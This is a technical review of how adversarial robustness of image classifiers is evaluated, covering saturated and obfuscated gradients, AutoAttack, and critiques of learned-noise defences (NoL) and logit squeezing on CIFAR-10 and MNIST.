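### A loss that stops giving directions

Standard PGD follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. For an image with correct class y, this gradient is

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{j\neq y} p_j\,(\nabla_x z_j-\nabla_x z_y),$$

where p_j is the probability the network gives class j. If the network is extremely confident in the correct class, every p_j in the sum is close to zero. With a logit gap of 110, for example, the rival class has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸. That is below the smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the computer stores it as zero. The sign of zero is zero, and the image stays where it is however many steps the attack takes.

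Dividing all the logits by 10 would reduce the gap to 11 without changing the network's predictions, and the gradient would be usable again. Croce and Hein tried this on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. At the original scale, almost every gradient entry was exactly zero, and PGD with 100 steps was ineffective. After they divided the logits by a constant, the same attack estimated the network's robustness much more accurately.

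Another remedy is to change the loss. The margin loss from Carlini and Wagner's work is the highest rival logit minus the correct class's logit, so it does not fade as confidence grows. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) also removes the effect of scale:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{j\neq y}z_j}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 12, 2 and 0, with the first class correct, DLR is −10/12, or about −0.83. Multiplying all three by 10 gives the same value.

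Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks. PGD's strongest overall setting, with momentum and steps of ε/4, reduced average accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin loss and 50.47% with DLR. APGD, which adapts the step size, reduced it to 54.00%, 49.46% and 48.53%. Replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses therefore lowered average accuracy more than adapting the step size did.

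### Gradients that mislead

More steps are also of little use if gradient masking gives the attack the wrong directions. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the design of a defence causes this, and they distinguish three types:

- Shattered gradients come from operations without a useful derivative, such as rounding, or from numerical errors. Their remedy runs the defence normally to get its output but uses a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If a preprocessing program returns nearly the same image, for instance, the attacker can treat its derivative as 1.
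- Stochastic gradients come from randomness at prediction time, so a single draw gives an unreliable direction. The attacker can average over many draws.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a defence that runs an optimisation loop on each image. Rewriting the problem in other variables can avoid that loop.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine learning conference that were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one in part. The attacks ran for 100 to 10,000 steps, depending on how many they needed to converge, but those steps were effective because the researchers had repaired the gradient.

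An attack can also fail because it leaves out part of the defence. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini examined a system that cleans each image with a trained denoising network before classifying it. Its designers had claimed security only against attackers who did not know about the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini ran ordinary PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, which reduced ImageNet accuracy to 0% at a budget of 4/255. Running more steps against the classifier alone would not have tested the combined system.

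### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more draws per image, finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- Some images survive even when the attack has no limit on the perturbation.
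- Raising the budget substantially does not increase the attack's success.

Transferred adversarial images fooled Mądry and colleagues' wide standard-trained network more often than direct PGD-7 did, which is a mild case of a black-box attack outperforming a white-box one.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, also recommend checking that the attack has converged. Doubling the number of steps should not increase the attack's success, and a plot of success against steps should level off. They further recommend attacking a similar undefended network, where the attack should succeed, and trying at least one attack that uses no gradients. Comparing attacks image by image can reveal that PGD fails on some images where a gradient-free attack succeeds, even if both have the same overall success rate.

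Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient. A useless defence could pass every item, so an evaluator still has to ask how each defence might be stopping the attack.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, the test that the RobustBench leaderboard uses. An image counts as robust only if none of the four attacks makes the classifier mislabel it.

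| Component | How it searches | Weakness of plain PGD it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Adapts its step size over 100 steps | Fixed step size |
| Targeted APGD with DLR | Tries to reach each of nine wrong classes, with 100 steps for each | Saturated cross-entropy |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary to each of nine wrong classes | Reliance on maximising a loss |
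| Square Attack | Changes random square patches and keeps changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries | Reliance on gradients |

AutoAttack gave lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 deterministic networks from published defences. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the one exception, the two results differed by 0.03 points. Its original evaluation used a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, so PGD can evidently match AutoAttack on some networks when given 36,000 steps per image.

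No single component was reliable in every case. The next table shows percentage accuracies for four CIFAR-10 defences, by Mądry et al., Atzmon et al., Pang et al. and Xiao et al. The budget is 0.031 for the Atzmon and Xiao defences and 8/255 for the other two.

| Defence | Originally reported | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD, DLR | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
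| Atzmon | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Pang | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

On Mądry and colleagues' network, the gradient attacks give similar accuracies, and even the earlier PGD-20 figure of 45.8% was within two percentage points of AutoAttack's. On Pang and colleagues' network, accuracy is 89.48% under the attack that uses cross-entropy loss but falls to zero under the one that uses DLR loss. On the last network, the gradient-free attack lowers accuracy the most, which is a sign of gradient masking.

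Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network shows a weaker form of the same sign, with 88.56% accuracy under Square Attack and 90.57% under both versions of APGD. This may be because the thresholds in the network's first layer leave many pixels with a zero gradient.

Even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues reduced the accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' network from 18.50% to 7.40% by restarting Square Attack 30 times.

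In *Less is more?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) measured what each attack in the test contributes, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and four networks. On the three networks without obfuscated gradients, adding targeted APGD to cross-entropy APGD raised the success rate by 1.5 to 3.6 points at a budget of 8/255. Adding FAB and Square Attack then raised it by at most 0.1 points, but the test took more than four times as much computation. On the fourth network, which relied on obfuscated gradients, targeted APGD raised the success rate from 64.3% to 75.6%, FAB left it unchanged, and Square Attack raised it to 86.5%. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, is therefore mostly a safeguard, but an evaluator cannot know beforehand whether testing a new defence will require it.

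### A test that has converged but is still too weak

In *MemLoss*, Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) ran both of the usual convergence checks on a ResNet-18 trained with their method, which reuses adversarial examples from earlier in training. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, increasing the number of steps from 40 to 1,000 lowered accuracy from 52.23% to 52.10%, and going from one to 20 runs of PGD-40 lowered it from 52.23% to 51.82%. They take these small changes as evidence that the attack is close to its full strength and that the network does not obfuscate gradients.

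Their other results suggest a narrower conclusion. The next table covers networks trained for 70 passes through the data instead of 50. TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training. TRADES balances accuracy on clean images against stable predictions under perturbation, and MART puts more weight on misclassified images. All figures are percentages.

| Training | PGD-40, cross-entropy, 5 restarts | PGD-40, margin loss | AutoAttack |
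|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 48.17 | 48.36 | 45.83 |
| TRADES | 51.72 | 49.90 | 48.84 |
| MART | 52.71 | 48.84 | 47.22 |
| MemLoss with TRADES | 52.97 | 50.89 | 49.79 |

AutoAttack lowered the MemLoss network's accuracy about three points further than PGD did, although convergence checks on its sister network had found almost nothing left to gain. Those checks show that PGD with cross-entropy is near its limit, but a different attack may lower accuracy further. Here, changing only the loss lowered accuracy by about two points, far more than 960 extra steps did in the convergence check.

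The choice of attack also affects which method looks better. MART beats TRADES by a point under PGD with cross-entropy but loses to it by more than a point and a half under AutoAttack. The standard-trained network has 0.0% accuracy under every attack in the table.

### Reading a claim of the form "x% under PGD-k"

The following questions help to judge how far the network's true robust accuracy might lie below the reported percentage.

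- What are the budget and the step size? With a random start, k times α should be at least 2ε, unless clipping narrows the range.
- What happens when k doubles? If accuracy keeps falling, the attack has not converged.
- How many restarts did the attack use, and did the researchers keep the worst result for each image? Averaging over runs gives a higher accuracy.
- Which loss did the attack follow? A result with cross-entropy alone needs a second test with a margin or DLR loss.
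- Did the attack include the whole defence, with any preprocessing and noise? If predictions are random, it should average gradients over many draws.
- Did a different kind of attack, preferably including one without gradients, give a similar result?
- How many images did the test use? At an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about three points for 1,000 images and one point for 10,000.

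## What does learning the noise during training add?

Almost all random noise points in harmless directions, so some researchers let training adjust the noise instead of drawing it afresh for every image. Panda and Roy (2018) called their method ExL in *Explainable Learning*, the first version of their paper, and later renamed it Noise-based Prior Learning (NoL). NoL makes a network clearly harder to fool with one or two gradient steps, or with images made on another network. White-box PGD removes most of that gain within seven steps, and after 20 steps accuracy is below 5%, as it is for an undefended network.

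### The algorithm

NoL is a form of noise modelling, with one learned template for each of the 64 positions in a training batch. For CIFAR-10 the templates hold 64 × 3,072 = 196,608 numbers, which start between 0.8 and 1. An image x becomes x′ = x ⊙ N, where N is the template for its position and ⊙ stands for pixel-by-pixel multiplication. After each batch, the program takes a step down the gradient of the loss for both the weights and the templates:

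$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L,\qquad N\leftarrow N-\eta_{\text{noise}}\,\nabla_N L .$$

Each batch uses the same 64 templates. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images fill about 780 batches, so each template is applied to about 780 images per pass, and Panda and Roy trained their CIFAR-10 network for 120 passes. A template therefore can't adapt to any single image. The templates also change slowly because their learning rate starts at 0.001, compared with 0.1 for the weights. Panda and Roy kept this rate low because NoL networks tend to overfit if the learning rates are badly tuned.

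At test time, the program uses the average template. Before any learning, this average is close to 0.9 everywhere, because averaging 64 random numbers removes most of their variation. Using it would do little more than darken the picture by 10%.

NoL needs hardly any more computation per batch than standard training. Backpropagation already computes gradients back to the network's first layer, and one more multiplication gives the gradient for the templates.

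### Fresh noise and learned noise

Noise augmentation averages the loss over random draws that nobody controls. NoL minimises the loss over the noise as well:

$$\min_{\theta,\,N}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,L(\theta,\,x\odot N,\,y).$$

Adversarial training has a maximum over the perturbation where this formula has a minimum.

The templates also vary less than the noise in most studies of noise augmentation. Numbers spread evenly between 0.8 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.058, so at the start of training a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 0.029 (7/255) across templates. Darker pixels vary less, and black pixels don't vary at all. Yu and colleagues trained on Gaussian noise more than three times as strong.

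Panda and Roy argue that NoL's robustness comes from learning the noise. They say training on randomly perturbed images only reduces overfitting and cannot produce the same robustness, citing Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST experiment. But their listed training settings include no network trained on fresh random noise and none with noise templates frozen at their starting values. Without those two controls, it is hard to tell how much of any gain comes from the learning.

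### Why multiplying works better than adding

Panda and Roy also tried adding the templates to the images. They varied the update rule as well, using either the whole gradient or only its negative entries. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 test images.

| How the noise enters | Gradient entries used | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | 88.9% |
| Multiplied | Negative only | 87.1% |
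| Multiplied | All | 85.1% |
| Added | Negative only | 78.1% |
| Added | All | 77.1% |

Multiplicative noise lowered clean accuracy by about two points, and additive noise lowered it by more than ten. On MNIST, additive noise badly disrupted the digits, while multiplicative noise strengthened the pixels that form the digit and left the background dark.

The chain rule gives a likely reason. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to one pixel value of the multiplied image x′, the gradient with respect to the matching template entry n is

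$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}=x\,g .$$

Suppose a pixel value x of 0.6 is multiplied by a template entry of 0.85, so the network receives 0.51. If g, the gradient of the loss with respect to that input, is −0.5, the gradient for the template entry is 0.6 × −0.5 = −0.3, and a learning rate of 0.001 raises the entry to 0.8503. For a black pixel, x is 0, so the entry doesn't change, and the product stays black whatever the entry is. If the template is added instead, the gradient for the entry is g. Training can then change the empty background too, adding the same marks to every picture that uses the template.

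The starting values may have made additive noise look worse than necessary. Panda and Roy state that they started the noise between 0.8 and 1 in all their experiments. Multiplying a pixel by a number in that range changes it only mildly, but adding the same number shifts it by most of the range from black to white. Additive templates that started near zero might have done less harm.

The update subtracts only the negative entries of the gradient, so a template entry can rise but never fall. Pixels that help the network therefore become brighter, and the rest keep roughly their starting factor.

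Panda and Roy trained a small network on MNIST and found that its average template gradually took on the centred shape of a handwritten digit. They saw this as a sign that the model had found "the *right explanation*" as well as the right prediction. The formula above suggests a more modest interpretation. If the program stores black as zero, template entries in the corners, where no digit has ink, receive no gradient and keep their initial values, so a centred shape would appear even if the network had learned nothing about explanations.

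### White-box results

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The two-step attack, an iterated version of FGSM, comes from the 2018 version of the paper, and the PGD results come from the 2019 revision.

| Data set and budget | Attack | Standard training | NoL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | PGD-40 | 22.3 | 29.4 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | PGD-100 | under 5 | under 5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Two steps | 26 | 56 |
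| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD-7 | under 5 | 8.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD-20 | under 5 | under 5 |

Under one-step FGSM on CIFAR-10, the standard network scored 50.6% and the NoL network 62.5%. At two steps, the standard network's accuracy had halved while NoL's had barely changed, so NoL's lead grew to 30 points. By seven steps, NoL's accuracy had dropped to 8.8%, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

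The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100, which has similar pictures in 100 classes. The NoL network kept 19% accuracy under PGD-7 but less than 5% under PGD-20. Learned noise seems to slow the attack without removing most of the adversarial examples it eventually finds.

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave 58.4% under PGD-7 and 57.3% under PGD-20, so 13 more steps cost it about one point.

The table gives accuracy at 20 steps only as "under 5%", which on a 10,000-image test set could mean anything from 0 to nearly 500 correct answers. NoL may therefore keep a small advantage that the table doesn't show, but it would have little practical value.

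The MNIST figures at 40 steps are harder to interpret because the attack was far from converged. Another 60 steps took the undefended network's accuracy from 22.3% to under 5%, so the seven-point lead at PGD-40 comes from comparing two unfinished attacks. The attack had not converged even though the budget of 0.1 is small, and 40 steps could cross the whole box twice if each step was 0.01, as in Panda and Roy's other MNIST attacks.

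Panda and Roy also tested budgets of up to 32/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. PGD-7 with steps of 2/255 cannot fully use the larger budgets, so accuracy under this attack is weak evidence of robustness at those budgets. Their text reports white-box accuracy of over 25% for NoL, but the 8.8% and 19% in their own results for the two data sets are more reliable.

Panda and Roy do not present NoL as a white-box defence on its own. In the 2018 version of their paper, they wrote that "models trained with ExL noise remain vulnerable to WB [white-box] attacks". In the 2019 revision, they again acknowledge that NoL alone is not a strong defence and recommend combining it with adversarial training.

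Fresh random noise may work as well as learned noise. Yu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, trained on Gaussian noise, kept 11.61% accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255, compared with less than 5% for NoL. This counts against the claim that only learned noise can give any white-box robustness, but it does not establish that random noise is better, because the two studies used different network designs and may have used different attacks.

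### Why the template cannot stop the attack

At test time, the average template n̄ is a fixed multiplication in front of the network. When an attacker adds a perturbation δ, the network receives

$$\bar n\odot(x+\delta)=\bar n\odot x+\bar n\odot\delta .$$

The template multiplies the picture and the perturbation by the same factor at each pixel. Where that factor is 0.9, a change of 8/255 shrinks to 7.2/255 before it reaches the network, but the picture also becomes 10% darker, so the change is still as large relative to the picture as it was before.

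The template does not hide the gradient either. The attacker's gradient for a pixel is the template entry times the gradient at the network's input. As long as the entry is positive, both gradients have the same sign, and PGD uses only the sign. Having to attack through the template therefore doesn't hinder an attacker who knows it. The method also uses no randomness or rounding at this step that could mask the gradient.

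Any lasting robustness must come from the weights that the network learned alongside the templates. The white-box results suggest that those weights make a single gradient less useful to an attacker, which helps against attacks of one or two steps but not against a longer PGD run, because later steps can correct earlier errors.

### Larger gains against transferred images

NoL performs much better when the attacker makes adversarial images on a different network. For CIFAR-10, Panda and Roy made FGSM images on a separate standard-trained network and tested them on four versions of ResNet-18. Two used ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial images made on another network to the training set. The accuracies below, in per cent, are from the 2018 version of the paper.

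| Training | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.8 | 65.3 | 58.0 | 50.2 |
| NoL | 87.1 | 80.0 | 74.8 | 68.2 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 86.3 | 80.9 | 75.0 | 67.1 |
| Ensemble adversarial training with NoL | 86.4 | 83.1 | 79.2 | 72.6 |

Against transfer attacks, NoL alone did about as well as training on transferred adversarial images, although it used none. Across four kinds of transfer attack at 8/255, the lowest accuracy rose from 50.3% to 80% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.2% to 60.3% on CIFAR-100.

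These results don't carry over to white-box attacks. The network with ensemble adversarial training scored 80.9% on transferred FGSM images at 8/255 but only 19% under the two-step white-box attack, below the undefended network's 26%. Adding NoL raised its white-box accuracy to 49%, but that attack had only two steps. NoL alone scored 56% against it and 8.8% against PGD-7.

Part of the transfer gain may arise because the attacker's network had standard training and so may have learned different features from the target. For MNIST, Panda and Roy also made the attack images on a network trained with NoL. The next table shows the target's accuracy under the most damaging of four transfer attacks, at a budget of 0.1.

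| Target network | Images made on a standard network | Images made on a NoL network |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.1% | 85% |
| NoL | 79% | 81% |

The NoL target scores four points higher than the standard one when the attacker's images are made on a standard network, but four points lower when they are made on a NoL network. Averaged over the two sources, both targets score about 80%. Panda and Roy emphasise that images made on a NoL network are less damaging to both targets. An attacker with both networks would therefore use the standard one against either target, and NoL would keep its lead of about four points.

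They used only standard-trained sources in their other tests of NoL alone, so the 30-point gain on CIFAR-10 might shrink if the attacker trained a substitute with NoL. But the MNIST results are not enough reason to dismiss a gain that large.

Some black-box attackers query the target model and use its full confidence scores to improve the attack, rather than relying on transfer. Panda and Roy expect the combination of NoL and ensemble adversarial training to be vulnerable to these attacks.

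### Adding learned noise to adversarial training

The best white-box results come from combining NoL with PGD-based adversarial training. The combined method multiplies clean and attacked images by the noise templates and updates the templates more slowly on the attacked images. On CIFAR-10, adding NoL raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 57.3% to 59.2%, while clean accuracy hardly changed, going from 83.2% to 83%.

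With 10,000 test images, the choice of images could produce a difference of about 1.4 points between two networks of this accuracy, so the 1.9-point gain is probably not just sampling luck. But this calculation leaves out the small differences between networks trained separately by the same method.

The baseline is also unusually high. A ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training kept 48.17% accuracy in Mahdi and colleagues' PGD-40 test with five restarts, nine points less than the same design in Panda and Roy's test. Panda and Roy trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images, which may explain some of the difference, but their attack may also have been weaker. If PGD-20 overstates both networks' robustness by several points, a stronger attack could easily erase a two-point lead.

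The gain on MNIST was much larger. At a budget of 0.4, accuracy under PGD-100 rose from 4.5% for adversarial training alone to 20.1% with NoL added. Researchers usually train on MNIST with a budget of 0.3, and Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network also failed abruptly above that level. NoL seems to soften that failure, though the network still misclassifies about four in five images. Panda and Roy acknowledge that the combination fails when the perturbation is much larger than in training.

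Repeating the MNIST test with an attack that uses no gradients would be useful, because Square Attack did more damage than APGD to Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. The 2019 revision could not have included AutoAttack, which was released later.

### Does NoL model adversarial examples?

Panda and Roy offer a probabilistic account of why learned noise should help. Let A stand for the adversarial inputs. Bayes' rule relates the best answer for an image to a model of how the inputs arise:

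$$\arg\max_Y\, p(Y\mid X,A)=\arg\max_Y\, p(A\mid X,Y)\,p(X\mid Y)\,p(Y).$$

Adversarial training works on the left-hand side by teaching the network to label attacked images correctly. A generative model would instead work on the right-hand side by learning how images and their adversarial versions are distributed in each class, but such models are difficult to train. Panda and Roy assume that the learned noise covers some of the adversarial inputs. They replace A with the noise N and infer that training the classifier on noisy images implicitly fits p(N | X, Y).

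The equation is correct, but the inference from it is weak. By the same rule, ordinary training, which fits p(Y | X), would implicitly model how the images in each class look, yet nobody concludes that standard classifiers are good models of images. NoL's loss rewards only the correct label, not an accurate p(N | X, Y).

The assumption that the noise covers adversarial inputs is also doubtful. Panda and Roy support it by pointing out that the gradient for the noise is aligned with the gradient for the image. With g as before, the two are

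$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}=x\,g\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}=n\,g .$$

When pixel values and template entries are positive, the two gradients have the same sign, but FGSM adds a step in that direction and NoL subtracts one. Where an attacker would brighten a pixel to raise the loss, the template update would darken it, or leave it unchanged if the program uses only negative gradient entries.

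The template then multiplies other images, for which the same change might be harmful. NoL can therefore still expose the network to some difficult inputs, but only by accident, as random noise does. Panda and Roy call their account partial and state that guaranteed robustness would also require a model of the images themselves and noise that spans the whole space of adversarial inputs.

### Principal components

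A second line of evidence comes from inside the network. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most and ranks them by the amount of variation. Panda and Roy applied it to the first layer of ResNet-18, using 700 CIFAR-10 test images and adversarial versions they had made with FGSM on another network.

In the leading components, clean and adversarial images looked alike. They diverged in the later ones, which account for little of the variation in normal images. To measure the divergence, Panda and Roy computed the cosine distance between each clean image's vector u and its adversarial version's vector v, then averaged it over the images:

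$$D=1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

This measure is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. It was lower in the NoL network than in the standard one. The first hundred or so leading components also accounted for about 90% of the variation in the NoL network, compared with 76% in the standard one.

A first layer that responds less to minor directions would plausibly dampen transferred perturbations, which fits the black-box results. It would help less against an attacker who can search for harmful changes in the directions the layer still responds to strongly. The adversarial images in this analysis were transferred, so the measurements do not cover this kind of attacker.

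Two other findings limit what we can infer about robustness from the variance. NoL alone had the highest share of variation in the leading components, ahead of NoL with ensemble adversarial training, although the combined method was more accurate under transfer attacks. Panda and Roy attribute this mismatch to examining only the first layer. In deeper layers, however, the difference between NoL and standard training shrank, and in the last block, which feeds the output, NoL no longer had the higher share.

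The first layer's variance was also identical for clean and adversarial inputs in both kinds of network. Panda and Roy conclude that variance alone cannot distinguish what a network has learned about clean images from what it has learned about adversarial ones, so they also measure the distance.

### Fewer bad directions and a smoother loss

Panda and Roy also estimated how many different directions lead to an error. They used Hadamard matrices, which are square grids of +1 and −1 whose rows are all perpendicular. Multiplying the signs of the loss gradient by each row gives perpendicular perturbations that have the same L∞ size and are all partly aligned with the gradient. In a regular Hadamard matrix with 64 rows, for example, every row has 36 entries of one sign and 28 of the other. If the gradient entries are similar in size, each perturbation raises a linear loss by one eighth as much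 as FGSM would.

On 350 CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255, about 20% had 128 or more such error directions under standard training. With NoL, about 15% had 64 or more. NoL therefore appears to shrink the space of harmful perturbations around an image, but an attacker needs only one of them. The measurement also takes only a single step in each direction, so it cannot find errors that only an iterative attack would reach.

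For the last of their analyses, they plotted the loss on a plane through an image x:

$$x+\epsilon_1 s_{\text{BB}}+\epsilon_2 s_{\text{WB}},$$

where s_BB holds the signs of another network's gradient and s_WB those of the target's own. The standard network's loss rose steeply in both directions. NoL made the surface smoother, mostly in the direction taken from the other network. In the white-box direction it still curved sharply, and Panda and Roy give this as the reason for the lower white-box accuracy.

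The plots closely match the results for transferred images and one-step attacks. They cannot explain how the network behaves under PGD-20, because the plane covers only two of 3,072 dimensions and PGD leaves it as soon as the gradient changes direction.

### Later work on learned noise

The journal version, *Implicit adversarial data augmentation and robustness with Noise-based Learning* (Panda and Roy, 2021), added tests on Tiny ImageNet. According to its abstract, the learned noise performs implicit adversarial data augmentation, and NoL combined with adversarial training consistently outperforms earlier techniques in both white-box and black-box tests.

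The templates change to lower the loss, so the augmentation is not adversarial in the usual sense. The claim about combining the methods is more plausible, given the earlier gains on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, though those gains were measured only against PGD attacks.

*Parametric Noise Injection* (2019) describes another way to learn noise. The method adds noise to the network's weights or to the signals between layers. The noise is still random, but training adjusts its strength. The method also includes adversarial training from the start, so any gain has to be judged against adversarial training alone.

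Learned noise gave practically no gain on MNIST. Under white-box PGD, a standard-trained network had 0.6% accuracy and an adversarially trained one had 94.75%. Three versions with learned noise scored between 94.65% and 94.99%, and the choice of test images could easily produce differences this small. When the researchers kept the learned noise in training but switched it off for testing, the three versions scored between 93.81% and 94.55%, slightly below adversarial training without noise. *Parametric Noise Injection* gives these results less weight than its others because MNIST is a small grey-scale data set on which adversarial training already does well.

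## Can noise combined with other training changes match adversarial training?

Yu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, trained with Gaussian noise alone, had 11.61% accuracy under PGD-20. Shafahi and colleagues added a second change to the training objective and, without using any adversarial examples, reported about 50% accuracy, compared with about 47% for adversarial training. When they ran longer attacks, their method's accuracy fell to 40.94%, below that of adversarial training. Similar methods have done far worse in other researchers' tests.

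### Two ways to keep logits small

Shafahi and colleagues tried label smoothing and logit squeezing, which both discourage large logits. With strength a and N classes, label smoothing sets a target probability of 1 − a + a/N for the correct class and a/N for each of the others. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities equal these targets, so the ideal gap between the correct logit and each of the others is

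$$\ln\frac{1-a+a/N}{a/N}.$$

With ten classes, the ideal gap is about 3.7 for a = 0.2 and 0.42 for a = 0.95. Ordinary training has no ideal gap, because a wider gap always lowers the loss.

Logit squeezing penalises the size of the logits directly, with a strength β.

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) ran a control experiment that penalised differences between the logits of randomly paired clean images, which usually belonged to different classes. To their surprise, this "clean logit pairing" made networks much more accurate under PGD. They suspected that it worked by shrinking the logits, so they tried penalising logit size instead. This method, called logit squeezing, worked even better on MNIST.

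Adversarial training also shrinks the logits, and Shafahi and colleagues hoped that shrinking them directly would flatten the gradients, but this is not guaranteed. Robustness depends roughly on the ratio of the logit gap to the gradient gap, and dividing every logit by ten leaves that ratio unchanged.

### What the noise contributes

On MNIST, neither regulariser gave any robustness without noise. The table shows percentage accuracy under white-box PGD-40 with cross-entropy loss and a budget of 0.3.

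| Training | Noise σ | Clean | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise alone | 0.5 | 99.23 | 11.75 |
| Label smoothing, a = 0.2 | None | 99.36 | 0.00 |
| Label smoothing, a = 0.2 | 0.5 | 99.20 | 76.81 |
| Logit squeezing, β = 2 | None | 64.14 | 0.00 |
| Logit squeezing, β = 2 | 0.5 | 99.21 | 79.13 |
| Adversarial training | None | 98.8 | 93.20 |

Label smoothing gives the fairer comparison of training with and without noise, because the network trained with logit squeezing but no noise did not classify clean digits well. Adding noise to label smoothing raised accuracy under attack by almost 77 percentage points and hardly changed clean accuracy.

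Shafahi and colleagues explain this using the data manifold, the thin region of image space that contains realistic pictures. A regulariser applied only to training images can flatten the network's response on the manifold, but adversarial examples lie slightly off it. Training on noisy images also applies the regulariser off the manifold.

The effect of noise strength fits this account. With a = 0.2, accuracy under PGD-40 rose from 15.59% at σ = 0.1 to 70.97% at σ = 0.3, peaked at about 77% between 0.4 and 0.5, and fell to 66.34% at 0.7. Shafahi and colleagues found that, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, weaker noise protected better against FGSM and stronger noise protected better against iterative attacks.

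But the manifold argument concerns only distance, and an attacker also chooses a direction. Noise with σ = 0.5 moves an MNIST image a Euclidean distance of about 14, while a perturbation within the 0.3 budget can move it at most 8.4. The noise therefore moves images far enough, but almost never in the directions PGD would move them.

On clean test images, label smoothing with noise made the logits' gradients smaller and more similar in direction, so a change to the image that lowers the correct logit tends to lower the others too. Logit squeezing with noise also made the gradients smaller, and it widened the logit gap. In the layer before the output, both combinations left about 400 of 1,024 units almost inactive, as adversarial training did. These similarities do not show that the networks are equally hard to attack.

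### The CIFAR-10 claim under longer attacks

Shafahi and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with much stronger regularisation. The next table gives percentage accuracy under white-box PGD-20 at 8/255. Noise strengths are on the 0 to 255 scale, so σ = 30 is about 0.12 on a 0 to 1 scale.

| Training | Clean | Cross-entropy | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezing, β = 10, σ = 20 | 92.68 | 52.55 | 48.78 |
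| Squeezing, β = 10, σ = 30 | 90.49 | 52.30 | 49.73 |
| Smoothing, a = 0.95, σ = 30 | 90.70 | 53.93 | 40.68 |
| Smoothing, a = 0.95, σ = 40, longer training | 86.12 | 46.82 | 19.27 |
| Adversarial training | 87.25 | 45.84 | 46.90 |

Label smoothing beats adversarial training only if the attack uses cross-entropy. The likely reason is that the smoothed targets make all nine wrong classes almost equally probable, at about 9.5% each. The cross-entropy gradient weights each wrong class by its probability, so the attack pushes the image toward all nine at once. With the margin loss, the attack pushes it toward only the closest one. In the fourth row, changing only the attack's loss from cross-entropy to margin lowers accuracy by more than 27 points.

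Logit squeezing holds up better, and it is the basis of the 50% claim. Shafahi and colleagues tested the network with σ = 30 further by running PGD with the margin loss for more steps:

| PGD steps | 20 | 40 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.73% | 45.33% | 42.36% | 41.58% | 40.94% |

They describe the effect as small, but the longest attack fools more than a sixth of the images that survived 20 steps. They acknowledge that the squeezed network is less robust than the adversarially trained one under such strong attacks. Mądry and colleagues' network keeps 44.04% accuracy even under AutoAttack.

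Restarts had a smaller effect. With cross-entropy, nine runs lowered accuracy from 52.3% to 49.86%, though nine runs can miss images on which PGD rarely succeeds. Shafahi and colleagues tested restarts and long runs separately, with different losses, so they did not measure their combined effect.

They ran two checks for gradient masking. In the first, a very large budget eventually reduced accuracy to 0.00%, which rules out a complete failure of the attack but not a partial one. In the second, they plotted the loss on two-dimensional slices around eight images and found no obvious bumps, which is weak evidence about a space with 3,072 dimensions.

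Another of their networks, trained with a = 0.9 and σ = 30, looks more suspicious. Its accuracy was 33.89% under PGD-20 but 2.04% under FGSM at the same budget. Either PGD missed most of the adversarial examples or the figures contain an error. An error is possible because the network's accuracy on transferred images was also only about 10%, the level of random guessing.

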